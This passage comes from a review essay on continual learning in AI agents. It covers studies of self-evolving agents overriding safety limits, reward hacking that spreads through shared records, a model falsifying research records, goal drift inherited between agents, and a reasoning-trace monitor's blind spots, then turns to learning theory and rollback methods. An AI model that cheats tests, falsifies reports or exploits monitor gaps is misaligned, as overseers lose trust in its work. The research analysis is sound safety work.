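Tools were the weakest point because a mistake in a tool affects every task that uses it. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked it to. Memory failures often came from losing the context of a fact, such as when it was true or whom it concerned.

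The gap between 43.9% and zero overstates the effect of self-evolution, because Das and colleagues searched for cases like these. They started with tests that the unchanging agent passed. A program then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the self-evolving agent failed and the unchanging agent still passed. The zero is therefore largely a product of the search. Such a search is useful for finding out what can go wrong, but it can't show how often that happens in ordinary use.

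A fairer comparison uses every version of the tests that the search produced. The self-evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the unchanging ones failed 833 (24.3%), so the gap shrinks to about eight percentage points. In 514 cases only the self-evolving agent failed, and in 242 only the unchanging one did, so some updates may have made the agent safer. This comparison is still biased towards the finding, because the search aimed for tests that only self-evolving agents would fail. The very small p-values that Das and colleagues report treat the attempts as independent, but many attempts were rewordings of the same test, so the p-values overstate how certain the result is.

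### Watching an agent's reasoning

Das and colleagues also found that, for Kimi K2.5, the unsafe behaviour was often visible in the agents' written reasoning. Self-evolving agents recognised a safety limit and overrode it in 39.2% of their reasoning traces, compared with 20.8% for unchanging agents. They kept unsupported claims in 69.6% of traces, compared with 43.3% for unchanging agents.

The team built a monitor from these signs. A classifier flags traces in which a risk enters the agent's plan and stays there, and a language model then checks whether the risk is still unresolved. On 192 traces it had not been trained on, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%). It caught about nine in ten failures from controller files and memory but only 54.8% of those from tools. An agent can reason sensibly and then call a tool whose flaw appears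 nowhere in the reasoning.

Harmful outputs made up 41% of this test set. If only 1% of outputs were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 93% of the monitor's alarms would be false. The monitor also needs access to the full reasoning, but GPT 5.6 Luna provides only summaries, in which the two kinds of agent looked much more alike, and Grok 4.3 encrypts its reasoning.

### Misalignment or sensible economy?

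Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, argue that experience can push an agent past a threshold, after which its own rewards influence its behaviour more than its training does. In one experiment, agents solved mathematics problems either by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2 points, or by writing and running code, with a penalty of 0.7. They first solved up to five easy problems that didn't require code, then faced a hard one. Their weights stayed fixed, but they kept a record of past choices and rewards.

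Han and colleagues had trained two versions of a small Qwen model to use the tool, one with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each model used the tool on 157 hard problems, followed by its accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | No easy problems first | After 1 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
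| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 / 32.5 | 47.8 / 26.8 | 45.9 / 22.3 | 47.1 / 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 / 54.8 | 52.9 / 52.9 | 32.5 / 47.8 | 24.8 / 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 / 62.4 | 58.6 / 52.9 | 36.9 / 52.2 | 28.7 / 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 / 59.2 | 41.4 / 52.2 | 26.8 / 52.9 | 17.2 / 45.2 |

Tool use fell sharply in all three Qwen models. The two that had been trained to use the tool started out more accurate than the untrained one but ended less accurate. With 157 problems, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about four points, so the final ranking could be due to chance.

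Using the tool less is not necessarily misalignment. Using it deducts an extra 0.5 points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer enough to make up for the deduction. In the paper's description, solving a hard problem earns 5 points, so the tool has to raise that chance by more than 10 percentage points. But in the sample prompt, a hard problem earns only 1.2 points, so the tool has to raise it by about 42 percentage points.

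The GRPO model's tool use fell by 40 percentage points, which raised its score by an average of 0.20 per problem. Its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, which lowered its score by 0.70 per problem if a correct answer was worth 5 and by 0.17 if it was worth 1.2. With the lower reward, the model slightly increased its overall score by using the tool less, as its instructions told it to do. With the higher reward, its overall score fell because it had learned the wrong lesson from the easy problems. A user who only wanted correct answers would be worse off in both cases, but under the lower reward the incentives would be at fault.

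### Eight agents and a threshold

In another experiment by Han and colleagues, eight agents each decided whether to "collude". Training had already given some of them a preference against colluding. If at least $t$ agents colluded, everyone's money grew by 20%. Otherwise, the colluders lost 20% and the rest kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw what the others had done.

With a threshold of four, the untrained model's collusion rate was 76.8%. DPO training reduced it to 57.1% and GRPO training to 35.7%, but the rates rose again over the three rounds. The same happened with a threshold of two. With thresholds of six and eight, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to almost nothing. The group's collusion therefore rose or fell depending on whether the first attempts succeeded.

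"Collusion" is a strong word for this behaviour, which in the sample prompt means investing in a shared pool that benefits everyone if it succeeds. How the behaviour spread is more interesting. In one run with a threshold of four, five agents invested in the first round, then seven, then all eight. The latecomers gained nothing by joining, because five investors were already enough for everyone to get the full return. They seem to have copied a successful majority.

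Training held up better in a third experiment, in which two camps bargained over a number, such as a noise limit. Over six rounds, agents trained to stick to their side rarely abandoned it, while untrained agents abandoned theirs more and more often.

### Drift that survives a restart

If agents learn from one another, resetting one agent's memory doesn't remove the others' influence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The rules forbade agents from writing code just to satisfy particular tests and required them to report a task they couldn't complete. To cheat, an agent had to make the faulty test pass.

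Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier programs, labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. Given that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

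In the experiments, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap may partly reflect differences between problems, since some make cheating easier for every agent, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated.

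When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the cheats in the record, 59 of 172 agents who saw one still cheated. The record may encourage cheating partly by seeming to permit it and partly by showing how to do it, since it contains a program that passes when every honest one fails. Warnings from honest teammates worked best before a cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied an accepted one.

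These agents had fixed weights, and a newly started agent copied what it found in the record, so restarting an agent does little if it then reads the same record. Emptying the record is not enough either if the conversation continues. After the record was emptied, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose record had been empty from the start. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the influence therefore stayed in the conversation rather than passing through the notes.

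Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. How far cheating spread depended on the problem. On one problem, with no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, while on another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to other work.

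Agents can also take over a changed goal from another agent's history. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated fund whose instructions were to maximise profit, while messages from others urged them to cut emissions. If $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the instructed goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in stocks that serve the competing one, drift is

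$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}},$$

which runs from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift). Over 30 steps, an older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted and all the newer ones stayed close to 0. But when newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued in its direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the instructed goal.

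In a related test, the instructions switched the goal from emissions to profit partway through. Most models recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept old stocks they should have sold. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, though it may be closer to a failure to undo a predecessor's investments.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes ideas and goals that agents spread by persuading other agents. These survive when the agents' contexts are cleared because the agents have written them into files. They failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. The evidence from real incidents is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents that picked up exploits from a shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

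### Three routes to changed goals

Most of these experiments measured behaviour, which can change without the agent's goals changing. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that continual learning could change goals as well, and describes three ways this might happen.

One reason for drift is that developers lose control over how training generalises. Before release, they can choose training tasks carefully and remove those that reward bad behaviour. A continual learner may get most of its training on the job, from tasks that nobody has screened this way. The post compares this with people whose work changes them, such as professionals who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. Earlier research found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated situations.

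This route has the most evidence. Shao and colleagues found that harmless practice can weaken refusals, and Das and colleagues found that a rule learned in one setting can do harm in another. Neither study shows that an agent acquired a new goal. The post also suggests that jobs lasting weeks could push agents to reason more about long-term consequences, but this is conjecture.

Another route is value systematisation, the hard case from the start of this section. According to the post, agents are likely to reflect on their goals when those goals conflict, when they meet situations for which people have no settled preferences, or when they change their minds about a basic concept such as consciousness. Developers may also encourage this reflection. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them. A continual learner can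 save any conclusion it reaches this way and build on it later.

One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The post argues that planning already involves asking whether subgoals are worth pursuing, so the agent will have a habit of questioning goals. It acknowledges that this habit may not extend to the agent's highest goals, and that several other researchers disagree. None of the experiments in this section tested whether agents reorganise their values this way, so this route is conjecture, though a reasonable one.

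Finally, values can spread between copies of an agent through shared memory. Companies may give thousands of copies a common memory or common weight updates so that each doesn't have to learn the same lesson separately. The post cites researcher Alex Mallen's argument that values which favour gaining long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give an agent a reason to pass them on. Such values would also tend to be dangerous.

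Vaid's results support the premise that behaviour can spread through shared text. They also show that this spread doesn't require any wish for influence, since agents copied a cheat merely because it was there. But little of the effect reached a fresh agent that had only its predecessor's notes, so the experiments don't show that changed values would last beyond one conversation. It is still conjecture that stable values would spread this way during ordinary work, and that the three routes would reinforce one another, as the post suggests.

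According to the post, these risks depend on whether updates are bounded and whether people can read them. An agent with unbounded updates can move arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested, like the model above when nothing removes the deviation. The post expresses hope that companies won't release such agents to the public, but predicts that open-source versions will appear once continual learning is common. If unbounded agents turned out to be much more capable, other developers would be under pressure to adopt unbounded updates too.

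The post generally prefers text memories to weight changes because people can read text, but text is also easier to copy. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, it could pass its changed goals to a new agent by copying those files, without access to the model's weights.

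## What theories of learning from experience predict

People, animals and organisations also learn without resets. A company can't rerun last year with a different strategy, and a child who fears dogs after being bitten can't go back to before the bite. Psychologists and organisation theorists have long studied how such learners go wrong. Some of their explanations apply closely to artificial agents, while others depend on things that software lacks, such as a body, a reputation or colleagues who might object.

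### Experience that spoils later learning

In the 1930s, American progressive schools wanted children to learn from experience instead of drill. The philosopher John Dewey shared that aim in *Experience & Education* (1938), but argued that not all experience educates. He called an experience mis-educative if it has the effect of "arresting or distorting the growth of further experience". Drill can make a person quick at one thing but leave them in a rut. A pleasant experience can encourage carelessness, so the person gets less out of later ones.

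Dewey's argument rests on what he calls continuity, the idea that every experience changes the person who has it and so affects what they get from the next. Each experience also changes their surroundings, as when a child learns to read and can then learn from books. Both effects apply to a continual learner, since each update changes the agent and each action can change its later data.

Dewey's critics objected that a person can also grow as a burglar, by becoming more expert. Dewey replied that the question is whether growth in that direction helps or hinders growth in other directions. By this standard, what a learner can learn afterwards matters more than how much it has improved at its current task.

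Dewey's theory therefore predicts loss of plasticity, and some of the experiments described earlier fit it well. The over-trained language models that Liu and colleagues studied were in something like Dewey's rut. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, how well a model learned its second task depended on what it had trained on first. None of these researchers set out to test Dewey's theory, which doesn't cover the mechanisms they proposed.

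Dewey expected an educator with wider experience to notice where a child's experience was heading. An agent learning on the job often has only a reward in place of that educator. But its developers, unlike a teacher, can copy the learner and test the copy. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested how quickly copies of their models learned Vietnamese. That comes close to measuring Dewey's criterion, though how easily a model learns Vietnamese may not indicate how easily it would learn anything else.

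### Kolb's cycle

The educational theorist David Kolb built on Dewey's ideas in his 1984 book *Experiential Learning*, which describes learning as a cycle of four stages. Each stage has a rough counterpart in an artificial agent.

| Stage | A person learning to bake | An agent trained by reward | An agent with a text memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete experience | Bakes a dense loaf | Acts, then receives an observation and a reward | Attempts a task and gets feedback |
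| Reflective observation | Goes over what happened | Estimates how far the result differed from what it expected | Reviews the record of its attempt |
| Abstract conceptualisation | Concludes that the dough needed longer to rise | Changes its weights, which also affects what it does in similar situations | Writes down a general lesson |
| Active experimentation | Lets the next dough rise for longer, to see if that helps | Acts again, with some randomness | Uses the lesson on its next task |

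The match is weakest in the last row, because the baker changes one thing to test an idea, while most agents act to earn reward and test their ideas only by accident. An agent that saves a lesson after a success seldom repeats the task without it to see whether the lesson made any difference.

Much of the empirical criticism of Kolb concerns his Learning Style Inventory, a questionnaire that measures which stages a person prefers. People rank four endings to each sentence, one for each stage, so everyone's four scores add up to the same total. Kolb's theory predicts that people who score high on concrete experience score low on abstract conceptualisation, but the fixed total produces negative correlations anyway. If all four scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, then

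$$4\sigma^2 + 12\rho\sigma^2 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho = -\tfrac13.$$

Random answers would produce a correlation of about −0.33. Early versions of the questionnaire also often put people in a different category when they took it again. In 2008, the psychologist Harold Pashler and three colleagues reviewed research on learning styles in general and found no adequate evidence that people learn better when teaching matches their style.

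These criticisms are more serious for the questionnaire than for the cycle. But there is little evidence that people need all four stages of the cycle or go through them in order, so it works better as a checklist than as a source of predictions.

Kolb's cycle doesn't require the learner to ask whether it is pursuing the right goal, and an experiment by McKee-Reid and colleagues suggests that this is a gap. GPT-4o mini reflected on its low reward and then falsified its research records. In doing so, it went through something like the whole cycle and became better at earning a faulty reward.

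### Questioning the goal

Chris Argyris, who studied organisations at Harvard, distinguished between single-loop and double-loop learning. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) illustrates single-loop learning with a thermostat set to 68 degrees, which turns the heat on and off to correct the temperature but cannot question the setting. In double-loop learning, the learner also questions the objectives and policies behind its actions.

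An agent that learns from a fixed reward is a single-loop learner, because it changes its policy but not the reward its designers set. A better algorithm only helps it maximize that reward sooner. At Cursor, staff supplied the second loop when they rewrote Composer's reward. Silver and Sutton's adaptive reward would automate part of this work, but their scheme includes no way to question the goal of user satisfaction, so it amounts to one single-loop learner setting the reward for another.

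Argyris describes a large newspaper whose top managers competed with each other in ways that hurt the business. Most of them thought a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve the problem. A year after they introduced both, some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were now hidden inside the financial system. The managers who had most resisted discussing their rivalry admitted that it had become more difficult to tackle.

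Part of Argyris's explanation also applies to neural networks. Skilled workers do much of their work automatically, so neither they nor their managers can inspect the rules they follow. Senior managers therefore rely on abstract figures about results. Workers who think these figures are unfair may withhold information or falsify reports, and managers respond with still tighter controls. Developers also have to judge a network largely by its results, because they can't read its rules from its weights. Argyris's theory would predict that measured errors fall while others become harder to see, as in SpecBench, where programs passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

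The causes differ, though. Argyris's managers avoid awkward questions because they want to win and stay in control. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent doesn't question its reward because its algorithm has no step for doing so. Organisations also learn through their individual members, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Link between Individual and Organizational Learning* points out, so somebody may object to a bad goal, whereas a single agent has no colleagues to do this.

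It isn't obvious that the agent should question its own goals. It might notice a faulty reward, but it might also persuade itself to reject a good one, like the assistant in the earlier example that steers its users away from meat. In the closest test so far, Zhao and colleagues had coding agents review their own history for signs of hacking, with mixed results. Those agents only checked their methods against a goal the researchers had set, whereas Argyris calls for questioning the goal as well.

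### Pigeons fed by a clock

A learner can also have the right goal and be wrong about what achieves it. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the birds were doing. Six of the eight developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, another kept pushing its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies from side to side.

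Skinner proposed that each bird happened to be doing something when the food arrived, and so became more likely to do it again. The next delivery was then more likely to come during the same movement, and when it did, it strengthened the movement further.

One bird received food once a minute, and over many hours its habit gradually changed from a sharp turn of the head to the left, to a movement of the whole body, to a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. A few free meals brought the hop back. He then withheld food again until the hop died out. This time, free meals produced a different habit, walking about the cage, and the hop never returned.

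Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the study in *The "Superstition" Experiment* and recorded what the birds did in each second between meals. Four pigeons received free food, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals. Just after eating, they did various things, such as turning in circles or flapping their wings. As the next meal approached, they settled into one activity and kept it up until the food came. All four eventually pecked at the wall around the food opening.

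This is hard to reconcile with Skinner's account. If accidents of timing determined the habits, different birds should have done different things just before the food arrived. Accidental reward can't explain the circling and flapping either, because they almost never coincided with food. The pattern also hardly changed when birds had to peck a key to be fed. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that pigeons bring behaviour suited to food to the situation, and that reward then selects from it. They cite an experiment in which pigeons kept pecking at a lit key even though each peck turned off the light and prevented the food from arriving.

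Timberlake and Lucas (1985) still listed these as the two main explanations. Skinner stood by his observation, writing in *Upon Further Reflection* (B. F. Skinner Foundation) that he had repeated the demonstration many times and that the form of each bird's ritual was unpredictable.

Which explanation fits an artificial agent may depend on the behavior it starts with. A robot controlled by a network with random weights has no instincts, so accidents of timing can matter a great deal. A pretrained language model is more like Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons, because it already has many habits and reward makes some of them more common.

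### Success that doesn't depend on the action

Skinner's mechanism is easy to reproduce in a simple learner. Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B, and gets the same reward for both. Let $p$ be its probability of choosing A. After each reward, the agent makes the action it has just taken more likely:

$$p \leftarrow \begin{cases} p + \alpha(1-p) & \text{after A} \\ p - \alpha p & \text{after B}\end{cases}$$

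The expected change is $p\,\alpha(1-p) - (1-p)\,\alpha p = 0$, so the rule favours neither action. But each choice makes the same choice more likely next time, so every learner drifts towards always choosing one action. The quantity $p(1-p)$ is zero for a learner that always does the same thing, and its average across learners is multiplied by $1-\alpha^2$ at each step. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and learners start at $p = 0.5$, at least 96% of them choose one of the actions more than 95% of the time after 500 rewards. Roughly half of them favour A and half favour B, though they have no reason to prefer either.

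Most current algorithms learn from the difference between the reward and what the agent expected, so a constant reward stops changing the policy once the agent expects it. But when a long, successful attempt earns a single reward, these algorithms still credit its useless steps along with the useful ones. Those errors mostly average out over thousands of attempts, but they can't when a self-evolving agent writes a lesson after a single success.

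Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe the same problem in companies. They define superstitious learning as learning that feels convincing even though the learner is wrong about how actions and outcomes are connected. It is likely when the outcome hardly depends on what the organisation does. In very good times almost every routine succeeds, so a company becomes committed to whatever it happened to try early on. In very bad times everything fails, and the company keeps changing its routines, looking for one that works. Argyris and Schon give the example of managers who credit a new policy for a rise in profits that came from a better market. They cite March's suggestion that such beliefs appeal to managers because they support the idea that managers are in control.

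Organisations judge success against a target that changes over time. Levitt and March argue that if the target closely follows recent performance, beating it is almost a matter of chance. The randomness toggle that Farrahi and Mahmood gave their robot arm uses this kind of target, since it compares performance over the last 100 steps with performance over the 100 before. When performance is level, the toggle should switch on about half the time by chance. That does little harm if it only causes extra movement, but an agent that rewrote its instructions based on the same signal would learn superstitions, crediting its changes with results that were due to chance.

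Levitt and March also warn against frequent small changes. A company that changes its routines again before it can see what the last change did will probably drift at random rather than improve. A continual learner could reduce this risk by gathering more data before each update, as Cursor does with its large batches.

Software has an explicit reward, whereas departments in a company may disagree about whether a year went well. If a task can run in a simulator, developers can also repeat it a hundred times with a saved lesson and a hundred times without it. Removing lessons one at a time would separate the useful ones from the superstitious ones, which the all-or-nothing memory comparison by Shao and colleagues can't do.

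### Getting better at an inferior method

Practice can also keep a learner making the wrong choice even when its beliefs are accurate. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. An organisation gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it uses that procedure more and improves at it. As a result, it never gains enough experience with a better procedure to get good results from it. Their examples include the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine.

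They quote a formula from studies of aircraft production, in which the labour cost of the $n$th airframe is

$$C_n = C_1\,n^{-a}.$$

Suppose a firm's old method cost 100 the first time and $a = 0.3$. By the hundredth use it costs 25. A new method would cost 80 at first and improve at the same rate, so it is a fifth cheaper at every level of experience. But a manager who tries it once compares 80 with 25 and goes back. The new method would become cheaper only on its 91st use, because the old one would also have kept improving.

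If the learner has also lost plasticity, the trap can become permanent. Suppose the firm now learns more slowly, so that $a$ is 0.2 for the new method but still 0.3 for the old one. The new method then never catches up. Levitt and March add that learning quickly which procedure to use makes a trap more likely, while improving quickly at a new procedure makes it less likely. An agent that updates its preferences after every step but needs thousands of steps to master a skill is therefore more likely to be trapped.

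A developer can escape this problem by letting one copy of an agent keep working while another practises the new method 91 times, and then comparing the two. Few companies have this option. Speed also helps if practice requires few resources. Neither copying nor speed helps much when the agent has to practise on real customers.

Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, describe these traps as part of a wider pattern. Using existing knowledge brings results sooner and more reliably than exploring, so success tends to crowd out exploration. Failure can instead lead to too much exploration. Most new ideas are bad, even good ones work poorly at first, and ambitions fall more slowly than they rise, so a failing organisation may drop each idea before it has had time to work. A robot that acted more randomly whenever it missed a fixed target could get stuck in the same way, because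 the added randomness would keep it missing.

"The Myopia of Learning" argues that learning leads organisations to neglect the distant future, the wider system and their own failures. An agent that discounts future rewards neglects the distant future by design. Organisations neglect the wider system because whoever explores bears the costs, while everyone can copy the results, so each prefers to wait for others to explore. Agents with a shared record could face the same problem if each one earned reward only for its own tasks.

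Failures are easy to neglect because a competent learner sees so few of them. Levinthal and March expect nuclear safety engineers to become overconfident for this reason. If a plant had a 1 in 200 chance of a serious accident each year, about 82% of crews would work for 40 years without seeing one, and from experience alone they would estimate the risk at zero. A continual learner that has never entered a trap would likewise estimate its risk of entering one at zero.

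They also observe that learning makes results more reliable by reducing variation, which leaves an organisation less able to adapt when its environment changes. The experiments by Grieco and colleagues, in which robots learned worse as their actions became less varied, come close to testing this idea. But the cause they identified, a sharper loss landscape, has no obvious equivalent in a company.

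Natural learners do get one kind of reset. Companies that have adapted too closely to an old market fail, and new ones replace them. Levinthal and March suggest that this may work well for the economy as a whole, since existing companies exploit what they know while newcomers explore. An agent that can run and be copied indefinitely doesn't go through this turnover unless its developers choose to retire it.

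### The hot stove effect

People return to restaurants they liked and avoid those where they had a bad meal. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) explains that they find out when they have overrated a restaurant, because they go back, but not when they have underrated one, because they stay away. The hot stove effect got its name from Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They argue that learning itself can explain why individuals and organisations often seem to dislike risk and change, which researchers usually attribute to character or culture.

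Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true average is 0. A learner estimates its value by averaging the results so far and drops the option for good once the average is negative. Half the learners get −1 on the first trial and quit, so their estimate stays at −1. The others continue, but most of them eventually lose often enough that their average falls below 0 and they quit too.

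| Trials offered | Learners who have quit | Average estimate across all learners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 62.5% | −0.33 |
| 10 | 75.4% | −0.49 |
| 100 | 92.0% | −0.56 |

After one trial the group has no average bias, because half the learners believe +1 and half believe −1. The bias appears because the learners who believe +1 keep trying and correct their estimates, while those who believe −1 stop and keep theirs. In the long run every learner quits, and the average estimate settles at $1 - \pi/2 \approx -0.57$. If all of them had kept trying, the average would have stayed at 0 and each learner's typical error would have fallen to 0.1 after 100 trials.

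The wrong estimate doesn't reduce the learner's reward here if the alternative also gives 0. But if the option gives +2 or −1 with equal probability, its true average is 0.5. The chance $q$ that a learner ever drops it satisfies $q = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 q^3$, because after a +2 the learner's total has to fall by three points instead of one. This gives $q \approx 0.62$, so about 62% of learners permanently give up an option that is better than the alternative.

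Clearing the learner's memory would make it try again. If this happened every ten steps in the original example, no unlucky start would last more than ten steps. But the learner would also lose its good data, so three-quarters of learners would have quit again by the end of each ten steps, and the average estimate would still be −0.49. The reset helps much more if somebody else keeps the records, because the first trial after each reset is an independent toss, and the average of 100 such trials has a typical error of only 0.1.

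The bias arises even if a learner only chooses an option less often when it thinks the option is worse, without giving it up completely. Denrell (2024) extends the theory to such learners in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* reports a simulation and an experiment with people in which a related bias came from attending to only some features of the things being sorted.

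The theory predicts that an artificial agent will stop exploring too early and wrongly avoid risky or unfamiliar actions. The Bayesian agent described earlier, which tried an action at step 100 and never again, is an example worked out by calculation. In the nearest experiment, Farrahi and Mahmood kept the Reacher arm moving by scrambling its value estimates at every step, much like constantly resetting its memory. But those estimates were arbitrary and did not come from early bad luck, so the result doesn't test the asymmetry that Denrell and March describe.

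An agent that keeps trying the option corrects the error, unless the bad result was a trap. People can also hear from friends that the restaurant has improved. Whether copies of an agent help one another in this way depends on when they share what they learn. Suppose a thousand copies share one running average of the payoffs from the +2 or −1 option and update it after every trial. They behave like a single learner, so there is a 62% chance that all of them abandon the option. If each copy instead tries it once before they pool their results, the average is almost certain to be positive.

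### Kind and wicked environments

Feedback can confirm a false belief. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) illustrates this with the story of a New York doctor who, early in the twentieth century, became known for spotting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues and predicted the disease, and he was always right because his hands were spreading it.

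Hogarth and colleagues distinguish the setting in which someone learns from the setting in which they apply what they learned. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random noise, and wicked if it differs systematically. People need a kind environment to form accurate intuitions, though they can still draw bad conclusions in one. Hogarth and colleagues illustrate the types of mismatch with a manager who hires staff using a test.

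| Mismatch | The hiring manager | An artificial agent |
|---|---|---|
| The learning data leave out cases that matter later | Never sees how rejected applicants would have done | Learns from easy problems that a tool isn't worth using, then meets hard ones |
| The later cases are only part of those in the learning data | Doesn't notice that the best candidates have stopped applying | Learns partly from the clicks of viewers who have since left |
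| The learner's decisions or other treatment changed the results | Gives those hired good mentors, then credits the test | Rates asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals treated them more intensively |
| The two settings have nothing relevant in common | Judges by appearance | Applies a rule from insurance forms to a note about dinner |

The hot stove effect belongs in the first row because a learner who quits early never sees the results that would correct it. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, agents used their tool less after easy problems. This experiment comes closest to a direct test of a wicked environment, though using the tool less was not clearly a mistake.

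Hogarth and colleagues suggest deliberately making environments kind. In earlier work, Hogarth and a colleague let people watch simulated outcomes of probability problems that most people get wrong, and the participants' judgements became quite accurate. A simulator with resets can do the same for an agent if it resembles the environment where the agent will work.

A continual learner has an advantage when the mismatch comes from outside, because it keeps learning in the setting where people use it. If the applicants change, its data change too. Continuing to learn doesn't help when the agent's own actions distort the data. A larger sample reduces noise but doesn't remove a systematic bias, and each additional patient whose tongue the doctor felt gave him another reason to trust his method.

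## Checkpoints, anchors and repeated testing as substitutes for resets

Nobody can return a deployed agent's world to an earlier state, but developers can restore a saved copy of the agent, refresh part of its network, keep its behaviour close to a reference, or test it repeatedly. Each method does only part of what a reset did.

### What a rollback restores

To roll an agent back, developers need a complete checkpoint. If the agent has a text memory, the checkpoint must include its memory, instructions and tools as well as its weights.

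They also have to notice that an update was bad. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) calls for automated tests against a frozen baseline before a retrained model goes back into use. The baseline needs to stay frozen because small losses can add up. If each version only had to score within one point of the version before it, fifty updates could each lose half a point and pass, leaving the agent 25 points worse. Tested against the original version, the third update would fail. Noise makes small losses hard to detect with either baseline. With 1,000 test questions and a pass rate of 95%, chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.7 points.

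*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollback system for an agent's text memory. The system saves a snapshot of the whole memory each time the agent writes to it. A user can ask in ordinary words to undo something, and the system searches descriptions of past versions for the one the user means. From then on, the agent can read only that version. In tests, agents with this system were much better at answering as if the later information had never arrived than agents that relied on prompts or retrieval alone. The system does not try to undo anything outside the memory, such as a message the agent has sent.

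Few systems go even this far. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found 269 that dealt with retrieving memories and 27 that offered any kind of rollback. Those 27 cover restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last of these the most important and the rarest. To attempt it, developers need the agent to have recorded, when it acted, which memory led to which action.

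Suppose an email assistant spends a month sending messages without asking permission, and its developers then restore the version from before that month. The assistant goes back to asking, but the messages have already gone out. The user may have stopped checking the outbox, and other agents may have copied the assistant's notes. The month's logs may be queued as training data, and the next update could then teach the same habit again. The rollback also discards anything useful the assistant learned that month.

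Even inside the system, copies of a bad record can survive a rollback in summaries, other agents, and adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model). According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a rollback repairs only the copies someone has found, so developers should state which copies they repaired and which they could not reach.

Rollback works best when a fault appears suddenly, as it did with GPT-4o. When an agent drifts slowly, developers have no obvious last good version to restore, but a log of individual changes helps. *EvoArena* (2026) describes a memory that records what changed, why, and on what evidence. An agent that keeps only its latest memory may overwrite a rule that still holds for an older version of some software. With the log, developers could also remove one bad lesson and keep the rest.

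### Resetting part of a network

If a network has slowly lost plasticity, restoring an old checkpoint recovers some of it but discards what the agent has learned since. Partial resets are meant to restore plasticity without that loss.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) popularised periodic resets as a remedy for primacy bias, an agent's tendency to fit its early experiences too closely and then learn poorly from later ones. Each reset gives some or all of the network's layers new random weights. The agent keeps its replay buffer, a store of past experience, and relearns from it. Designers only have to choose how often to reset and how many layers to include. The resets, done at regular intervals, improved results on a wide range of tasks and overcame the bias where other ways of preventing overfitting, such as L2 regularisation, did not.

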